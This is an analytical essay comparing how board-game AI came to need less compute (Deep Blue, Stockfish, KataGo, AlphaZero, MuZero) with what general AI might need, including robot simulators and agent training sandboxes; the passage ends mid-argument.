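# Why the shrinking of board-game AI may not predict how much computing power general AI needs

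## The argument from games to general AI

The first programs to beat the best humans at chess and Go ran on very large machines. Within years, much smaller computers could match their play, and in chess a phone could. The argument from games is that general AI, a single system that handles many unrelated tasks, will follow the same course, appearing first in a data centre and later fitting on a device that anyone can buy.

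### What shrank

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips that only did chess. Its designer, Hsu (1999), reports in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and that a general-purpose processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to examine one. Each chip therefore did the work of up to 100 billion instructions a second, and all 480 together did the work of at most 48 trillion. Compute, the amount of calculation a task takes, is usually measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) rather than instructions, but the difference hardly matters for comparisons this coarse.

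Seventeen years later, in *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) tested the chess program Komodo 8 running on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top program of 2006, running on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. The phone won 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. With a 400-point lead, a player can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a 5–1 result corresponds to a lead of 280. Silver considered 2,800 a fair rating for the older program on the desktop and concluded that the phone played at well over 3,000, compared with about 2,850 for Kasparov.

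The 3,000 rating is uncertain because six games is a small sample and programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but the broad result is solid. Developers of the free chess program Stockfish wrote in their 2026 notes for version 18 that it is stronger than any human even on older or low-end hardware, and Stockfish 19 added up to 44 rating points.

A board-game program has two main parts, search and an evaluation function. Search looks ahead through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. The number of possible sequences soon becomes too large for any computer to examine, so the program stops at some point and applies the evaluation function, which scores the position reached without looking further ahead. Engineers once wrote evaluation functions largely by hand. Newer programs use a neural network, which stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters.

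A small recent system shows how much the network and the search each contribute. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess network of 6.32 million parameters and measured it against fixed settings of an older Stockfish. Choosing moves from the network alone, with no search, it rated about 1,658. Its rating rose to 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000, and 3,251 with 100,000, which takes an estimated five seconds or less. Looking ahead raised the same network from an amateur's rating to well above Kasparov's, though each tenfold increase in search added fewer points than the one before.

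Computers took longer to beat the best human players at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself (self-play). The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that it surpassed the original after three days and about five million games, on a smaller computer. *AlphaGo*, a page of University of Alberta course notes, predicts that commercial developers will "eventually" bring the technology to cell phones.

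In self-play training, the network suggests moves, search tests them and usually finds something better, and training then adjusts the network to predict both the moves that search selected and the final result. The improved network guides the next round of search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, ran this loop for Go on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, using about 41 chip-years in all. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program that trained on about 27 graphics processors (GPUs) for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, a Facebook replication of AlphaZero that had used 74 GPU-years on the same type of chip, roughly fifty times as much.

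KataGo also shows how little computing power a finished Go program needs. Its final network fitted on a single GPU, together with a training batch of 256 positions. The 19-day run produced 4.2 million games, or about ten seconds of one GPU's time per game, although some of those games used smaller early networks or smaller boards. Wu put the superhuman networks online for anyone to download.

### The inference, step by step

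Laid out in premises, the argument runs:

1. A fixed level of play moved from the largest machines to consumer devices.
2. The causes of that move were of a kind that applies to intelligent behaviour generally.
3. General capabilities resemble games in the respects that mattered.
4. So general AI will make the same move.

The historical premise is secure for chess, and the Go record also supports it. The claim about causes is harder to judge, because some of the savings came from ideas that would help almost any learning system and some from facts about a board. KataGo's savings came from both. Wu attributes much of its speed-up to improvements that aren't specific to Go, such as searching deeply on a quarter of the moves and briefly on the rest, so that the program finishes more games for the same compute. Further gains came from training the network to predict who would own each point of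 the board at the end. Predicting the parts of an outcome as well as the outcome itself could help other systems, but only where the outcome splits neatly into parts, as a Go score does by definition.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) gives a careful version of the full inference from games to general AI. Hippke finds that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, and suggests that future algorithms will likewise get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware. A "hardware overhang" exists when there is already enough compute and only the algorithms lag. Hippke treats the step from chess to other fields as something to test, notes that most problems are harder to measure than chess, and expects memory to set limits in many of them, since no algorithm could run a self-driving car on an Atari.

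### Running a finished system and training one

The conclusion contains two forecasts that people often treat as one. The first is that somebody who obtains a finished general system will be able to run it on cheap hardware. This concerns running compute, the computation a finished program uses each time it plays a move or answers a question. The second is that somebody with modest hardware will be able to create such a system, which concerns training compute, the computation used once to produce it.

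A program can take little computing power to run but a great deal to create, or the reverse. Some chess programs run on almost any device, but only after a great deal of earlier computation. The developers of Stockfish trained the network in version 18 on over 100 billion positions that a different neural program, Leela Chess Zero, had evaluated. In Go, the compute used to train the top programs grew even as the compute needed to reach any fixed level of play fell. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of the strongest network from KataGo's third major run at 6,730 GPU-days, about thirteen times the 2019 run. Developers often use more compute in training to get a strong program that needs little to run. Hippke notes that neural networks in general take orders of magnitude more compute to create than to run, and sees a risk that a system created once with a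 great deal of compute could then run on a very large number of slow, cheap machines.

The game record supports the forecast about running general AI more firmly than the one about training it. A phone can play chess better than any human, but nobody in this record trained a champion on one. Braun used eight GPUs for two and a half days. Wu reports that several people trained KataGo from scratch on single GPUs within days, but only to strong amateur level. Training has still become much cheaper. The roboticist Eric Jang, who spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026) that work which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute. Part of that saving comes from not being first. Jang knew that the method worked and could draw on years of other people's refinements, but the first builder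 of a general system will have neither advantage.

### What made Go convenient

AlphaGo's victories led some researchers to ask how much they showed about AI outside games. Kurenkov's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018) gives the longest list of features that make Go easier for AI. Go is deterministic (a move always has the same effect), discrete (positions and moves are separate and countable), static (nothing changes while a player thinks) and fully observable. Its rules are known, and play divides into separate episodes, each with an end. The game takes little computing power to simulate and is easy to score. Kurenkov even counts Go as "single-agent", although it has two players. The article concludes that Go may be "the hardest easy problem", because the only hard thing about it is the number of possible moves.

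Others have drawn up overlapping lists. Irpan (2018), a Google researcher, listed what the successes of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) had in common: nearly unlimited experience, a simplified version of the problem, a way to use self-play, and a clearly defined reward that is hard to game. Researchers interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) emphasised complete information, a plainly stated goal and perfect simulation. One of them, François Chollet, added that humans are not very good at games, so beating them is easier than it sounds. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to what DeepMind's engineers had built in before any learning began: the rules, the board, the tree search, and convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it occurs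 on the board. A blog analysis, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), also cites how well convolutional networks suit Go as one of two features special to the game that made the method viable.

These critics were mostly asking whether the methods that learned Go would learn anything else, rather than how much computing power that would take. A property on their lists counts against the argument from games only if the shrinking of board-game AI depended on it and general tasks lack it. Judged by this test, the properties bear on different premises of the argument.

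| Property of Go | Named by | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Clear result that a machine can score | Kurenkov, Irpan, Quanta Magazine | 1, because "a fixed level" needs a measure; 3, because many general tasks have no such score |
| Known rules, exact and cheap to simulate | Kurenkov, Quanta Magazine | 2, because search and self-play both run on the simulator; 3 |
| Two opponents with opposed interests | Marcus, Irpan | 2, because self-play then always supplies an equal opponent |
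| Patterns that suit convolutional networks | *AlphaGo Zero*, Marcus | 2, because this saving comes from the board |
| Complete information, no chance | Kurenkov, Marcus, Quanta Magazine | 3 |
| One narrow task | Kurenkov, Marcus | 3 |
| Modest human standard | Quanta Magazine | 3, because a small program may clear a low bar that a general system will not find so low |

The properties on Kurenkov's list deserve unequal weight. Complete information seems unnecessary, at least for reaching a superhuman level. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus, which could not see its opponents' cards, finished a 20-day match $1.7 million ahead of four professionals. But Irpan points out that Libratus did not use deep reinforcement learning, and Marcus takes the need for different methods in poker as evidence that no single recipe was at work, which counts against the view that the causes were general.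 The video game Dota 2 lacks most of the listed properties, and OpenAI's program still beat a team of human players, but its training used 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. One case cannot show that the missing properties were the reason training took so much compute, but it is consistent with the idea that these properties had reduced the compute needed for board games.

Chess, Go, poker and Dota 2 do share two properties. A computer can play any of them against itself as often as its owner can afford, and each game ends with a known result. If anything in the lists is an obstacle to the argument from games, these two properties are the most likely candidates.

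Irpan said that none of the properties is strictly required for learning, but that having more of them helps. Two years later Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, replied that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised, for example by learning from people's preferences where no reward function exists. So learning is possible without a given property, but it can be much harder. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, for example, tree search in Go proposes a better move at every turn, whereas simple reinforcement learning on a language model has to work out which of 100,000 or more tokens (the word fragments that the model produces) led to a right answer.

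### What follows if the analogy fails

If the critics are right that board-game AI shrank because of properties that general tasks lack, that removes one reason to think general AI will shrink too, but it isn't evidence that general AI will stay large.

The rule for updating on evidence makes this exact. Let S be the claim that general AI will shrink to consumer devices, and let G be the fact that game programs did. Then

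odds of S after learning G = odds of S before × P(G | S) / P(G | not S).

If exact rules and clear scores would have let chess programs shrink whether or not general AI is going to, then the game record was equally likely in both cases and doesn't change the odds that general AI will shrink. Somebody who thought this 40% likely on other grounds should still think it 40% likely. Dropping to 5% would treat the failure of the analogy as evidence that general AI won't shrink.

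Marcus reasons the same way about a related claim, concluding from AlphaZero's success that its mechanisms may well suffice for games with perfect knowledge, two players, opposed interests, no chance and discrete moves, with "diminishing effectiveness" further from that core. Beyond it, the mechanisms "may not suffice", and whether they do is an open empirical question. Kurenkov argues more bluntly that one can safely dismiss predictions of imminent general AI that rest only on AlphaGo. This argument does not apply to predictions with other support.

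The analogy between games and general AI may also hold only in part. If general tasks share some of the properties that let game programs run on little computing power, the record from games is still weak evidence that general AI will shrink too. The resemblance may be closer for some tasks, such as proving a theorem that a computer can check, than for others, such as negotiating a contract. Anyone arguing that general AI *cannot* shrink needs separate evidence, for instance that a general system must store some minimum number of facts that no cleverer algorithm could work out.

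## Where the savings in game-playing programs came from

The running compute that a program uses for one move is the product of two numbers:

running compute per move = positions searched × operations per position.

The computation needed to choose a move is the number of positions searched multiplied by the number of operations per position. Dividing this by the number of operations the machine performs per second gives the time the move takes. Pruning (skipping moves that can't affect the choice) and better evaluation functions reduce the number of positions a program has to search to play at a given level. Code tailored to the chip reduces the operations per position. Faster chips perform the same number of operations in less time and at lower cost.

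### One move by Deep Blue and one by Stockfish

Hsu puts Deep Blue's sustained speed at 200 million positions a second, about a fifth of its theoretical peak. At three minutes a move, the fastest pace the match conditions allowed, it could search 36 billion positions per move. At up to 40,000 general-purpose instructions per position, that is as many as 1.4 × 10^15 instructions per move.

Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, needed far less to play at Kasparov's level. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) lists its rating at different numbers of positions per move: 2,802 with 68,300 positions and 2,977 with 136,500. Kasparov's 2,850 therefore falls at roughly 83,000. A 500 MHz Pentium III, a home-computer chip of 1999, ran the program at 127,000 positions a second, or about 3,900 clock cycles per position. If one clock cycle counts as one operation, which is close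 enough here, the two moves compare like this:

| | Deep Blue | Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions searched | 36 billion | 83,000 | 430,000 times |
| Operations per position | 40,000 | 3,900 | 10 times |
| Operations per move | 1.4 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^8 | 4.4 million times |

Nearly all of the reduction came from searching fewer positions. Faster chips also reduced the time needed. The Pentium III would take about two-thirds of a second on such a move, while a good 2021 desktop processor, which searches 71 million positions a second, would take about a thousandth of a second.

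### Fewer positions, and less work on each

If a player has *b* legal moves at each turn, looking *d* turns ahead means examining about *b*^*d* positions. Alpha-beta pruning can skip most of them. If a move lets the opponent win the queen, for example, the program can reject it as soon as it finds that reply, without examining the others. A program that always examines the best moves first needs only about *b*^(*d*/2) positions, so it can look twice as far ahead with the same compute. It saves nothing if it examines the worst moves first. Hsu reports that searching four extra turns multiplied the number of positions Deep Blue examined by about a thousand, or 5.6 per turn, which is close to the square root of 32 legal moves.

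Another saving came from searching further only where it matters. A program that stops in the middle of an exchange of pieces will misjudge who is ahead, so quiescence search follows the captures until the position settles. According to Hsu, this multiplies the number of positions by two to four, but in an early measurement it was worth four extra turns of ordinary search, which would have required up to a thousand times as much computation. Deep Blue used both techniques. Later programs also cut short the search of moves that merely look unpromising, accepting the risk of missing something.

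A better evaluation function lets a program assess a position with less searching. In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a small neural network, NNUE, as an optional alternative to their handwritten function. The idea came from programs for shogi (Japanese chess). Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports tests in which the network gained about 90 Elo points at equal thinking time. Chess programmers often estimate that doubling the compute adds 70 points, and by that rule the network improved play as much as using about 2.4 times the compute would have.

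NNUE also keeps the operations per position low. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program updates the affected parts of the network and reuses the rest of the calculation. Older programs saved work more crudely, by skipping the detailed evaluation when one side was a queen down in a position that should have been level, because nothing in that evaluation could make up the difference. Hsu writes that in a typical 12-turn search, 60% to 90% of positions are out of balance by more than a pawn.

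How well the code fits the chip also matters. Hippke's list of search speeds implies that Stockfish 8 takes about 33,000 clock cycles per position on a 386 from 1989, 12,000 on a 1995 Pentium and 3,900 on the Pentium III. Newer chips do more in each cycle, and Stockfish's code takes advantage of this. Deep Blue was the extreme case, with custom chips that needed only about ten cycles per position.

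### A modern program on an old machine

The Deep Blue comparison overstates how much software improved, because Deep Blue's custom chips evaluated positions so quickly that IBM's engineers had little reason to reduce the number it searched. Comparing a slowed-down newer program with older home-computer programs is fairer.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke simulated slower hardware by capping the number of positions Stockfish 8 could search. The program played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs for calibration. Hippke then used old benchmark results to convert search speeds into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into calendar years.

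Stockfish 8 had an Elo rating of about 3,400 when run at around 100,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Its rating fell below 3,000 at a few thousand MIPS and reached Kasparov's 2,850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. The gap between Stockfish 8 and the programs of earlier years was at most slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

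Hippke put the error in the compute figures at perhaps 20% and certainly under 50%. The simulated old machines also had as much memory as the new ones, which is harder to correct for and probably makes them look stronger than they were. The gap also narrows on very slow machines, where no algorithm can do much computation. Stockfish 11 had by then added about 150 points at modern speeds, but Hippke suspected diminishing returns on old hardware and guessed that the gain there would stay below a thousandfold.

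Leela Chess Zero, which uses a much larger neural network, performed worse on slow machines. It reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 matched that with half the compute. Pruning can reduce how often a program runs its network, but each run takes a minimum amount of computation, and a large network may not fit in an old machine's memory.

In 2021 Hippke repeated the work using search speeds measured on real chips. This moved the estimate of the hardware needed to play at Kasparov's level from that of 1994 to that of 1997, still about nine years before home-computer programs of the day reached that level. These dates are uncertain because they depend heavily on how long the program may search. At the speeds listed, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 takes 13 seconds to search 83,000 positions. It is much clearer that additional search improves play less as the search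 gets larger. Halving the search from 17.5 million positions per move to 8.7 million lowered the program's rating by only 14 points, while halving it from 8,500 to 4,300 lowered it by 335.

### The old level of play or the new one

The follow-up answered a question from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he pointed out that newer programs play better partly because they are better in general and partly because they make better use of big machines. He proposed two matches to separate these effects. In one, the new program gets only as much compute as it needs to equal the old program running on its original machine. In the other, the old program gets as much compute as it needs to equal the new program running on a modern machine.

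Estimates of how much software contributed differ a great deal depending on the level of play. For the old level, Hippke's graphs compare Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, with Stockfish 8. They imply that 20 years of software progress would have let a team win that championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute, a gain of about 22% a year. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand, so by this measure software contributed much less than hardware.

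Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to reach the level of Stockfish 13, from 2021, a gain of 54% a year. This measure means little over longer periods, because extra compute can barely lift an old program to modern strength. When Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern processor, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. It had about 200 times more compute than on a 90 MHz Pentium, but this raised its rating by only 274 points.

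The old level of play is the right one for the argument from games, because a program's advantage at levels no human reaches doesn't help a fixed ability run on smaller machines. The 50-fold figure is therefore more relevant than the larger gains measured at the highest levels, although a team starting from a program that searched positions as wastefully as Deep Blue would have had much more to save.

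### Dividing the credit

Several people have tried to estimate software's share of the progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated how much improvement hardware should have produced and compared that with the total. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone (one handicap step) a year over three. In both games, the evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the improvement. Grace calls the chess estimates very noisy. For example, the top rating on one widely used list made a single large jump in 2008, when the list adopted faster computers and a much stronger program at about the same time.

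*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives computing power a far larger role. In its statistical analysis of chess ratings, factors other than computing power, including better algorithms, explain only 12% of the variation. But hardware and software improved together for decades, so the correlation between computing power and ratings also includes the effect of any software progress that kept pace with hardware. Experiments that change only the hardware or only the software avoid this problem.

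The shares credited to hardware and software also depend on which is swapped first. Rebel 6 rated 2,415 on its Pentium, and Stockfish 8 rated 3,302 on a modern machine, a gap of 887 points. If Rebel gets the modern hardware first, hardware accounts for 274 points, or 31%. If the software changes first, Stockfish 8 would rate about 2,870 at the 90,000 positions per move that Rebel had on the Pentium, which leaves about 430 points, or 48%, for hardware. These figures are rough because the ratings come from different lists and the two programs do different amounts of work per position, but the shares would depend on the order even with perfect data. "Half and half" is a reasonable summary of the chess record if it isn't treated as a constant.

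### The cost of learning

Training also takes less computing power than it used to, and there is an unusually detailed account of how KataGo achieved this. Wu made short training runs of about two days, each with one technique removed, and measured how much longer KataGo would have taken to reach the same strength without that technique.

| Technique | Specific to Go? | Saving in training |
|---|---|---|
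| Mixing many quick searches with a few deep ones | No | 1.37 times |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing its traces from the training data | No | 1.25 times |
| Giving the network a summary of the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Supplying Go concepts as inputs, with small endgame shortcuts | Yes | 1.55 times |

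KataGo's general techniques reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.6 and its Go-specific ones by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 9. That leaves unexplained a factor of between five and six in KataGo's fifty-fold advantage over ELF OpenGo. Wu suspects that several techniques help more in longer runs, and attributes some of the remainder to differences in engineering. Counted in doublings, a little over half of the measured saving came from techniques that might work outside Go. All of these techniques improve learning by self-play, however, so they still need a task with a simulator and a result.

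The saving applies only when playing strength is held fixed. KataGo's later, stronger networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

More training can also reduce the computation a program needs when it plays. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how much each could search when it played. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about fifteen times less search at the same playing strength, until the program was down to a single position per move.

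A little algebra shows when the exchange is worth making. Let *T* be the training compute, *S* the running compute per move and *n* the number of moves the program will ever make. Ten times the training with a fifteenth of the search costs less in total when

10*T* + *nS*/15 < *T* + *nS*, or *nS* > 9.6*T*.

If a program is needed for only one match, it makes sense to rely on search during play. If millions of people will use it, longer training makes more sense because each user then needs a smaller machine. Jones had expected compute during play to be worth much less than compute in training, and was surprised that it could replace training compute so readily. He explains that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them.

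Jones measured this trade-off only in Hex, but the underlying link between training compute and rating seems to hold more widely. Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). Harder games also take more compute to learn. In Jones's experiments, each one-step increase in board size multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven, or by about 120,000 from the smallest board to the largest.

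Stockfish's small network also depends on computation done in advance. Its developers trained the first NNUE networks on millions of positions that a conventional search had already evaluated. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, they combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero with billions evaluated by Stockfish itself, and could then train a good network in a couple of hours. That time excludes the compute used to train Leela and have it score the positions. By Stockfish 19, the training data had grown to hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs in this way is called distillation.

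Testing also used a great deal of compute, all of it on machines other than the phone that runs the finished program. Volunteers lend processor time to Fishtest, a system that plays games between the current Stockfish and each proposed change. By June 2026, according to *Stockfish (chess)*, Fishtest had used more than 20,200 years of processor time on over 10 billion games.

### What each saving needed

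Some of these savings would be available for almost any computation, and others depend on facts about board games.

| Saving | Property of games it relied on |
|---|---|
| Alpha-beta pruning | Exact knowledge of what follows each move, and an opponent whose gain is the program's loss |
| Quiescence search | Rules that show which positions are unsettled, such as those with captures available |
| Updating only part of the network | A small state, of which each move changes very little |
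| Skipping the detailed evaluation | A quick count, such as the pieces left, that usually decides the verdict |
| KataGo's general techniques | Cheap self-play with a definite result |
| KataGo's score and ownership predictions | A result that is the sum of visible parts |
| Training a small network on a larger one's evaluations | A single narrow skill, and a limitless supply of positions to evaluate |
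| Fishtest | A result that a machine can score, millions of times a day |
| Faster chips | None |

Alpha-beta pruning is by far the largest saving in the table, but Deep Blue already used it, so it helps explain how a machine could beat Kasparov in 1997 but not why such machines have shrunk since. The later software gains came largely from many small improvements, which take very precise measurement to find. The first test of NNUE took 60,000 games to measure its advantage to within about two Elo points. Testing on that scale is practical when a computer can play and score the games without help. Equally small improvements to a program that writes legal advice would be much harder to detect, and therefore harder to accumulate.

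## Exact, cheap simulators

A simulator is a program that computes what happens after any action in any state. A chess simulator takes a position and a legal move and returns the new position, along with the result if the game is over. It has four qualities that are rarely found together outside games. It is exact, because it applies the actual rules of the game. It is fast, because a move changes only a few squares. It can restart from any position, so a program can try a move, take it back and try another. And it needs no measured or recorded data, because the rules fit on a few pages.

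Game programs use simulators to practice, by playing whole games and learning from the results, and for lookahead, by searching through possible moves before choosing one. A program can also practice in the real world, though slowly, by acting and seeing what happens, but it can't use the real world for lookahead because it can't take back an action and try a different one from exactly the same state.

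### One cycle of AlphaZero's training

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the details of AlphaZero's self-play loop. The network starts with random parameters, and training then repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that look good or that it has rarely tried, and the simulator computes the positions they lead to. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the expected result and the probability that each move is best.
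2. The program picks a move, choosing more often the moves that it explored most, and the simulator updates the actual game.
3. When the game ends, the simulator scores it as a win (1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1).
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* for the positions in the game, plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here *z* is the final result and *v* the network's estimate of it, while *π* is the share of exploration that each move received and *p* the probability that the network gave it.
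5. The updated network plays the next games.

Lookahead happens in step 1, and steps 2 and 3 produce the practice games. In chess, AlphaZero's 5,000 chips played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 117 million a day. In Go, where games are longer and each move took more time, they played 21 million in 34 hours, or about 15 million a day.

Most of the simulator's work went into lookahead. Each chess move took 40 milliseconds. If each of the 5,000 chips processed one move at a time, together they produced about 4 billion moves in nine hours, or 92 per game. The program explored 800 lines before each move, so the simulator computed roughly 3 trillion positions that were never played.

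### Learning a model of the game

Nobody can write down the rules of most real situations. In *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, the robotics researcher Stein (2018) pointed out that AlphaZero has to compute future states exactly, which is trivial in Go and extremely difficult in the physical world. Stein suggested predicting less: a robot looking for its goal in an unfamiliar building doesn't need to know what the next room looks like, only how likely it is that the route leads through it. Stein and colleagues gave a simulated robot learned estimates of these probabilities, and it reached its goal much sooner than one that treated all unseen space as open floor. But their method worked only for navigation, and Stein left open how a machine could learn suitable abstractions for other tasks.

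*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero replaces the simulator inside the search with neural networks that learn their own abstraction of the game. One network converts the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another takes this list and a possible move and produces a new list, plus any points the move would earn. A third uses the list to estimate the expected result and the best moves. The numbers don't have to describe the board, because training only pushes the networks to make predictions, up to five moves ahead, that match the real game and the moves that the search preferred.

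MuZero, which looks ahead using a learned model instead of the game's true rules, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its lookahead remained as good as lookahead with the true rules even at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. So lookahead can work without a hand-written simulator, at least in games with fixed rules. Lookahead helped much less in 57 Atari video games, where the benefit levelled off at around 100 lines of play per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate there.

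MuZero still practised on the real games, which supplied the legal moves at each turn and the results. For its best Atari scores, it used 20 billion frames of each game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play, although training took only 12 hours. Another version also started from real games but reused them by searching them again with newer networks. It used only 200 million frames, or 39 days of play, but its median score was 731%, compared with 2,041% for the full version, on a scale where a human tester scores 100%.

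### Robots and approximate simulators

Robot simulators have to estimate friction, weight, lighting and the effects of contact, so they are never exact. In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. It succeeded in 83% of 100 simulated trials and 73% of 30 real ones, in rooms it had never encountered.

The simulator generated 650 hours of experience for the humanoid robot in about 40 hours on a single graphics processor. It also let the robot make eight attempts from the same starting state, so that training could favour whatever the successful attempts had done differently. Rayyan and colleagues call such restarts "essentially free in simulation and infeasible in the real world".

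An approximate simulator can also be misleading. The same team tested two variants of an earlier stage of the system, one with a different image-recognition network and one with a different way of expressing movements. They succeeded in 42% and 45% of simulated trials, but each failed all ten of its real trials.

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five control programs in simulation and on a real robot arm, using 45 matching layouts of household objects. The simulator ranked the programs correctly but overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. One program, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Real scores on such tasks were low largely because the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

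Even a simulator's ranking of programs isn't always reliable. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares a humanoid control program trained on real demonstrations with one trained on simulated demonstrations, and each performed better in the setting its demonstrations came from.

| Control program | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid trained in simulation (Rayyan and colleagues) | 83% | 73% |
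| Language model directing a trained grasping program (Hickok) | 84% | 64% |
| The grasping program alone (Hickok) | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 (Hickok) | 56% | 24% |
| Humanoid trained on simulated demonstrations (*Zero-HLM*) | 39% | 35% |
| Humanoid trained on real demonstrations (*Zero-HLM*) | 31% | 40% |

A large amount of practice in an inexact simulator can still be more useful than a smaller amount of real data. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports 120 real pick-and-place trials for each of several control programs. One program trained on simulated data clearly beat another that had the same network design but was trained on a large collection of real demonstrations. However, the simulator's errors are hard to find without a real robot to test on.

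### Sandboxes for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses software over many steps, for example to repair a program or fill in a spreadsheet. The closest thing it has to a game board is a sandbox, a copy of the software isolated so that the agent's actions can't affect anything outside it. Model developers turn sandboxes into training environments by adding tasks, each with an instruction and a grader that scores the outcome.

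Developers can build coding environments largely automatically, because public code comes with a history of problems and solutions. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes one such process. It starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and keeps those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each project. The process then keeps only the tasks where at least one test fails before the fix and all the tests that failed pass after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty. Another method produces more tasks by inserting bugs into working code. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

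To train AI on office work, companies build copies of websites and applications. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They report typical prices of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000. One company estimates that training then uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so a task can cost almost as much as the computing used to train on it. In Go, one set of rules is enough to generate as many games as a developer can afford to run.

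Some newer methods take much less money or effort. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the highest measured cost at about $12 per environment, for software engineering. The generator in *Tev* (2026) makes an environment in a median of 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, without a language model, whereas an expert needs hours to write a task by hand. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes 100 artificial environments that yielded 51,566 candidate tasks, using an average of about 4,000 language-model tokens per task. That figure excludes the work of turning candidates into finished tasks and checking them. The cheapest tasks may not save money overall, since a poor one can waste the compute used to train on it. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the website copies on offer are too buggy to be useful.

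A coding sandbox can be nearly as exact as a game board, because it often runs the real software, and developers can reset it. In *CrossEnv*'s tests, repeating the same actions after a reset gave the same outcome. But sandboxes are slow. According to *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every attempt needs its own software environment, which the training system has to set up and later reset. In *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a more efficient design raised the number of attempts per hour by up to 6.2 times and cut the memory per environment by a factor of nine, which suggests that much of the present overhead is avoidable. Sandboxes also depend on outside material, such as existing code or an expert's knowledge of accounting. And they reproduce software much better than they reproduce people, so an agent can practise sending an invoice more realistically than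 persuading a customer to pay it.

### Does a small program need a simulator?

Someone who doubts that general AI will shrink could argue as follows:

1. Without a simulator, a program can't practise cheaply.
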